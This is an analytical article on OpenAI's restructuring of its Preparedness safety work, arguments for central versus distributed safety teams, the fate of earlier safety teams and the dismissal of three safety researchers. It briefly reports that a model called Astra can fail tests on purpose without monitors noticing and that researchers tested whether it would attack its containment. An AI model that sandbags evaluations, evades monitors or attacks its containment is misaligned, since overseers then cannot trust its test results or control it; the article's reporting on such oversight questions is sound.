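OpenAI's own arguments come from Mark Chen, its chief research officer, and Greg Brockman, its president. Neither clearly referred to the Preparedness team. In a memo that Zeff obtained, Chen justified the July merger of safety and research by citing the faster pace of training and releases. A team that examines finished models needs time between the end of training and the launch, and that gap was shrinking. Safety staff who work beside the researchers can test early versions and start on safeguards while there is still time to change the training.

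According to CTech, Brockman argued for "deeper integration" because the models' growing abilities called for "more robust" safeguards. He doesn't seem to have explained why integration makes safeguards stronger. A plausible reason is that a separate team usually needs somebody else to make the changes it recommends, since refusal training is part of model training and containment is part of the computing systems that training runs on.

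Brockman also has an interest in the outcome. Zeff reported in July that Brockman was leading OpenAI's product teams and taking on its sales strategy, so he is responsible for products that safety staff may want to delay.

TNW mostly criticizes the change, but it also gives a practical argument for spreading the work across teams. It says a central function can become "the place where warnings go to be filed", because the people who write the assessments aren't those closest to the models. TNW adds that plenty of security organizations have moved their analysts closer to the engineers for this reason, though it doesn't name any.

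The Hugging Face incident partly supports this. In May, working close to the model helped staff notice the problem weeks before the break-in, but it didn't help their warning reach someone who would act on it.

Chen was worried about coordination, so his argument also fits the merger better than it fits a division by subject. Putting safety and research under one executive removes a boundary between groups, while giving biology and cybersecurity to different leads creates one, unless those leads already worked separately.

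### The case for a separate team

An OpenAI employee made an early case for a single team in the 2023 forum post *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*. The team would handle testing and forecasting, work out what protective measures OpenAI needed, and maintain the company's policy on developing dangerous models. One advantage of keeping these jobs together is that someone who discovers that a test has become too easy can go straight to the colleague who maintains the threshold that depends on it. Someone who sees AI research speeding up can also warn the biology testers that they have less time than they thought.

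A separate team might also find it easier to defend unwelcome results. A tester with a manager and colleagues who share the same job is presumably harder to overrule than one tester in a group trying to launch a product. Fortune (2024) reported in October of that year that Mira Murati, who had until recently been OpenAI's chief technology officer, had frequently had to settle arguments between safety-minded researchers and the commercial team.

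Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 about a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, and said that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. Miles Brundage, the company's senior adviser on AGI readiness, gave publishing constraints as one reason for resigning that October, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Brundage had his own team at the time, which suggests that having a separate team did little to protect against these constraints.

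TNW also argues that a named team helps with accountability, because regulators, reporters and OpenAI's own staff could point to it after something went wrong. The team never made the final decision, so it could answer only for the evidence, but that would still be useful. If a biology test missed a dangerous ability today, outsiders could name the head of safety but would not know who had designed the test.

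The head of a separate team can also have better access to the top of the company. When OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the members included Aleksander Mądry, then head of preparedness, alongside Sam Altman and other directors. Saachi Jain, Mia Glaese and probably Chen are now between an area lead and the top. But the access that came with the committee did not last. Obsolete found that by April 2025 only two of the five staff members named to it, the head of security and the chief scientist, were still in the same or similar jobs.

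### Leads under one head of safety

The arguments for one team and for several are easiest to make about extremes. OpenAI says its arrangement is neither extreme, since its area leads report to one head of safety. Placing the leads inside the product teams, as TNW first described them, would be a much bigger change. The table compares these two arrangements with a single team, and its entries are inferences from how each would work.

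| Question | One team with its own head | Area leads under a head of safety | Area leads in product teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far are testers from launch deadlines? | Depends on who manages the head | Depends on who manages the head of safety; at OpenAI, an executive for both research and safety | Not far, since the lead's manager wants to ship |
| Can it attract specialists? | Yes, if it has the budget | Yes, if it has the budget | Yes, and they work beside the engineers |
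| Who keeps ratings consistent? | The team's head, with the Safety Advisory Group | The head of safety, with the same group | The Safety Advisory Group, mostly alone |
| Who takes an objection upward? | The team's head | The head of safety | Each lead separately |

The arrangement OpenAI describes keeps much of what defenders of a single team want, provided Jain has time for it, but it may deliver less of what Brockman promised. If the same people still work together under the head of safety, the change brought them no closer to the researchers than the July merger already had. Moving them into other teams may have brought them closer, but it would make it harder for OpenAI to deny that it disbanded the team. OpenAI can both deny disbanding the team and claim "deeper integration" only if that phrase referred to the wider reorganization, which is possible.

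### Where the two sides disagree

The disagreement over depth of expertise is probably the least important. Everybody wants biologists to test for biological risk, and a central team can hire them. Dividing the work helps most when a test depends on tools or data that another group controls.

The strongest argument for a single team is consistency. Astra can fail a test on purpose without the monitors detecting it, which casts doubt on low scores in any subject. Under one head, everyone would probably correct for this in the same way. Three leads could each correct for it differently, or one could make no correction at all, and the Safety Advisory Group would know only if the reports showed the difference.

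OpenAI's record gives little support to the argument that a separate team is also more independent of deadlines. Fortune reported in October 2024 that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test GPT-4o for safety. The company launched that model in May 2024, when Mądry was running Preparedness as a separate team. He may have argued unsuccessfully for more time.

Spreading the work across teams didn't fix the problem either. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported in April that OpenAI had cut the time allowed for safety testing from months to days. Within a week, the company was describing preparedness work as distributed across several teams. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that it wasn't very fair to describe the testing as reduced. That same week,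 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

Other companies have had similar trouble. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then arguably the most capable model available, accessible before publishing a safety report for it. CTech wrote in August 2026 that, since the Hugging Face attack, similar behavior had been reported in models from Anthropic and Meta. These cases make it less likely that OpenAI's team structure was the main cause of its problems, though they don't show which structure is better. Competition between the companies is a more obvious explanation for the rushed testing and late reports.

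The testers had no formal veto under either arrangement. A strong head of preparedness might have had an informal one, but only while management wanted to keep that person. Obsolete noted that OpenAI removed Mądry from the job just days before senators wrote to Altman about "emerging safety concerns". His known successors also lasted less than a year, with Joaquin Quiñonero Candela holding the post for about eight months and Dylan Scandinaro for about five.

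Between those two, OpenAI had no publicly known head of preparedness for roughly ten months. During that gap, in June 2025, it did its early planning of biology safeguards, the kind of forecasting the team existed to do. The Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, happened while Scandinaro had the job. On July 25, when the team still had its own head as far as anyone has reported, Nolan quoted safety experts who thought the models responsible might already be in a category that required OpenAI to pause. Someone inside the company may have been making the same case, but if so, it had not visibly changed anything by then.

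A few cases like these can't settle whether one team or several works better, because the models were also getting much more dangerous. But they do count against the claim that OpenAI is safe when it has a Preparedness team with a head and unsafe when it doesn't.

### What became of three earlier teams

Since 2024, OpenAI has dissolved at least three other teams that worked on safety or its mission, and what happened afterward gives some idea of what to expect.

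OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, the month its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. The team was already in trouble because OpenAI, Fortune reported, had never given it the computing power it promised. A separate team that depends on others for resources can therefore fail without anyone formally closing it.

People kept leaving after the team ended. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, left for Anthropic in August. Kokotajlo told Fortune that month that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained. The closure does not account for all of these departures. Kokotajlo said that his own concerns about the company's culture began before the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, and he could not speak for everyone who had left.

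OpenAI still had a head of alignment in July 2026, and its researchers were testing whether Astra would attack its own containment. But the people doing alignment research and the promises made to them had changed a great deal.

The AGI Readiness team is a worse precedent. When Brundage resigned in October 2024, OpenAI disbanded it and moved its members to other departments. He wrote at the time that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for human-level AI. It is hard to find anyone at OpenAI who has studied that question full-time since, though parts of the work may have continued less visibly.

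After OpenAI ended its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, served as chief futurist for about five months. In July he told colleagues that he was leaving, after nine years of safety research. 龙 and 凤凰网科技, retelling the Financial Times report, describe this as part of a pattern in which senior people moved to new or vaguely defined posts before they left. Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, moved to "special projects" in April and had left by August.

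Scandinaro's move looks a little like Achiam's, but Scandinaro's new subject, the safety of AI that improves itself, is much more clearly defined than Achiam's role as "futurist". OpenAI also has good reason to want someone working on it.

Preparedness work is probably more secure than the work of any of these teams, because OpenAI has published rules that require it. The Preparedness Framework calls for a capabilities report whichever team writes it, and California law obliges the company to follow its published framework. No similar rule required a study of the world's readiness. The preparedness work most at risk is the work without a deadline or a required document, such as long-range forecasting and research on risks that have no threshold.

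### What staff said in August 2026

The Financial Times' anonymous sources were uneasy, but they mostly complained about constant change. One person close to OpenAI called the situation a little frightening and said getting safety right was urgent. Two people said the repeated reorganizations had exhausted and frustrated employees, who saw a recent buyback of nearly $7 billion in employee shares as a way out. No one in either Chinese account says that a particular test got worse because the work was divided.

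Both also quote a large investor in OpenAI who thought it normal to tidy up an organization before a share sale. That may be true of sales and finance, but preparedness depends more on people remembering why they decided borderline cases as they did, and frequent reorganizations make that harder under any structure. OpenAI might therefore have done better to choose either arrangement and keep it for two years.

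### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October

On October 1, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The public evidence doesn't support the inference that OpenAI broke up its catastrophic-risk team and then fired the people who objected.

No outlet reported that Korbak, Balesni or Wang was on the Preparedness team. Forlini reported that Korbak and Balesni worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine it. Balesni also worked across companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI models. Wang was a program manager on the safety team and had co-led the safety case program. This is all close to preparedness work, and safety cases would draw on the area leads' results, but it doesn't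 involve testing models for biological, cyber or self-improvement risk.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Journal's report concerned an allegation that the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. They denied wrongdoing in a letter of October 8. They also denied having told The Information, a technology news site, about their concerns over monitoring Astra. Each has described the dismissal somewhat differently:

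- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Wang** said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they had not finished doing so.
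- **Balesni** believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, as Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported.

OpenAI answered the next day in a post on X. It said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", CBS News reported. The investigation had also uncovered "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed, according to AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The company said it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns, and praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR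 or the Hugging Face incident.

Outsiders can't check most of this because OpenAI has not published the investigation's findings. Both sides agree that Korbak was in contact with METR and that Wang had access to the email account. The dispute is largely about whether they broke a rule and whether that was the real reason. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a rule and a company can enforce it more harshly against someone who has become inconvenient.

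The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending METR's work or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI has not ended METR's work. It said at the time that it was finalizing contracts with assessors, and METR was among the four it announced in November. The fear about reduced access is harder to rule out, given complaints about how narrow the auditors' access was.

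The case is relevant here mainly to the question of who can object. The three addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny, which cited TechCrunch. The first two are supposed to check OpenAI's decisions about dangerous models. The three had lost their jobs by then, and the public reply came from the company.

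A separate team would not necessarily protect staff who raise concerns. In 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had been on the Superalignment team, and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. A biology tester who worries about a launch today is in much the same position, whatever the team is called. The tester would need someone outside the management chain to hear the concern before OpenAI decided whether raising it had broken a rule.
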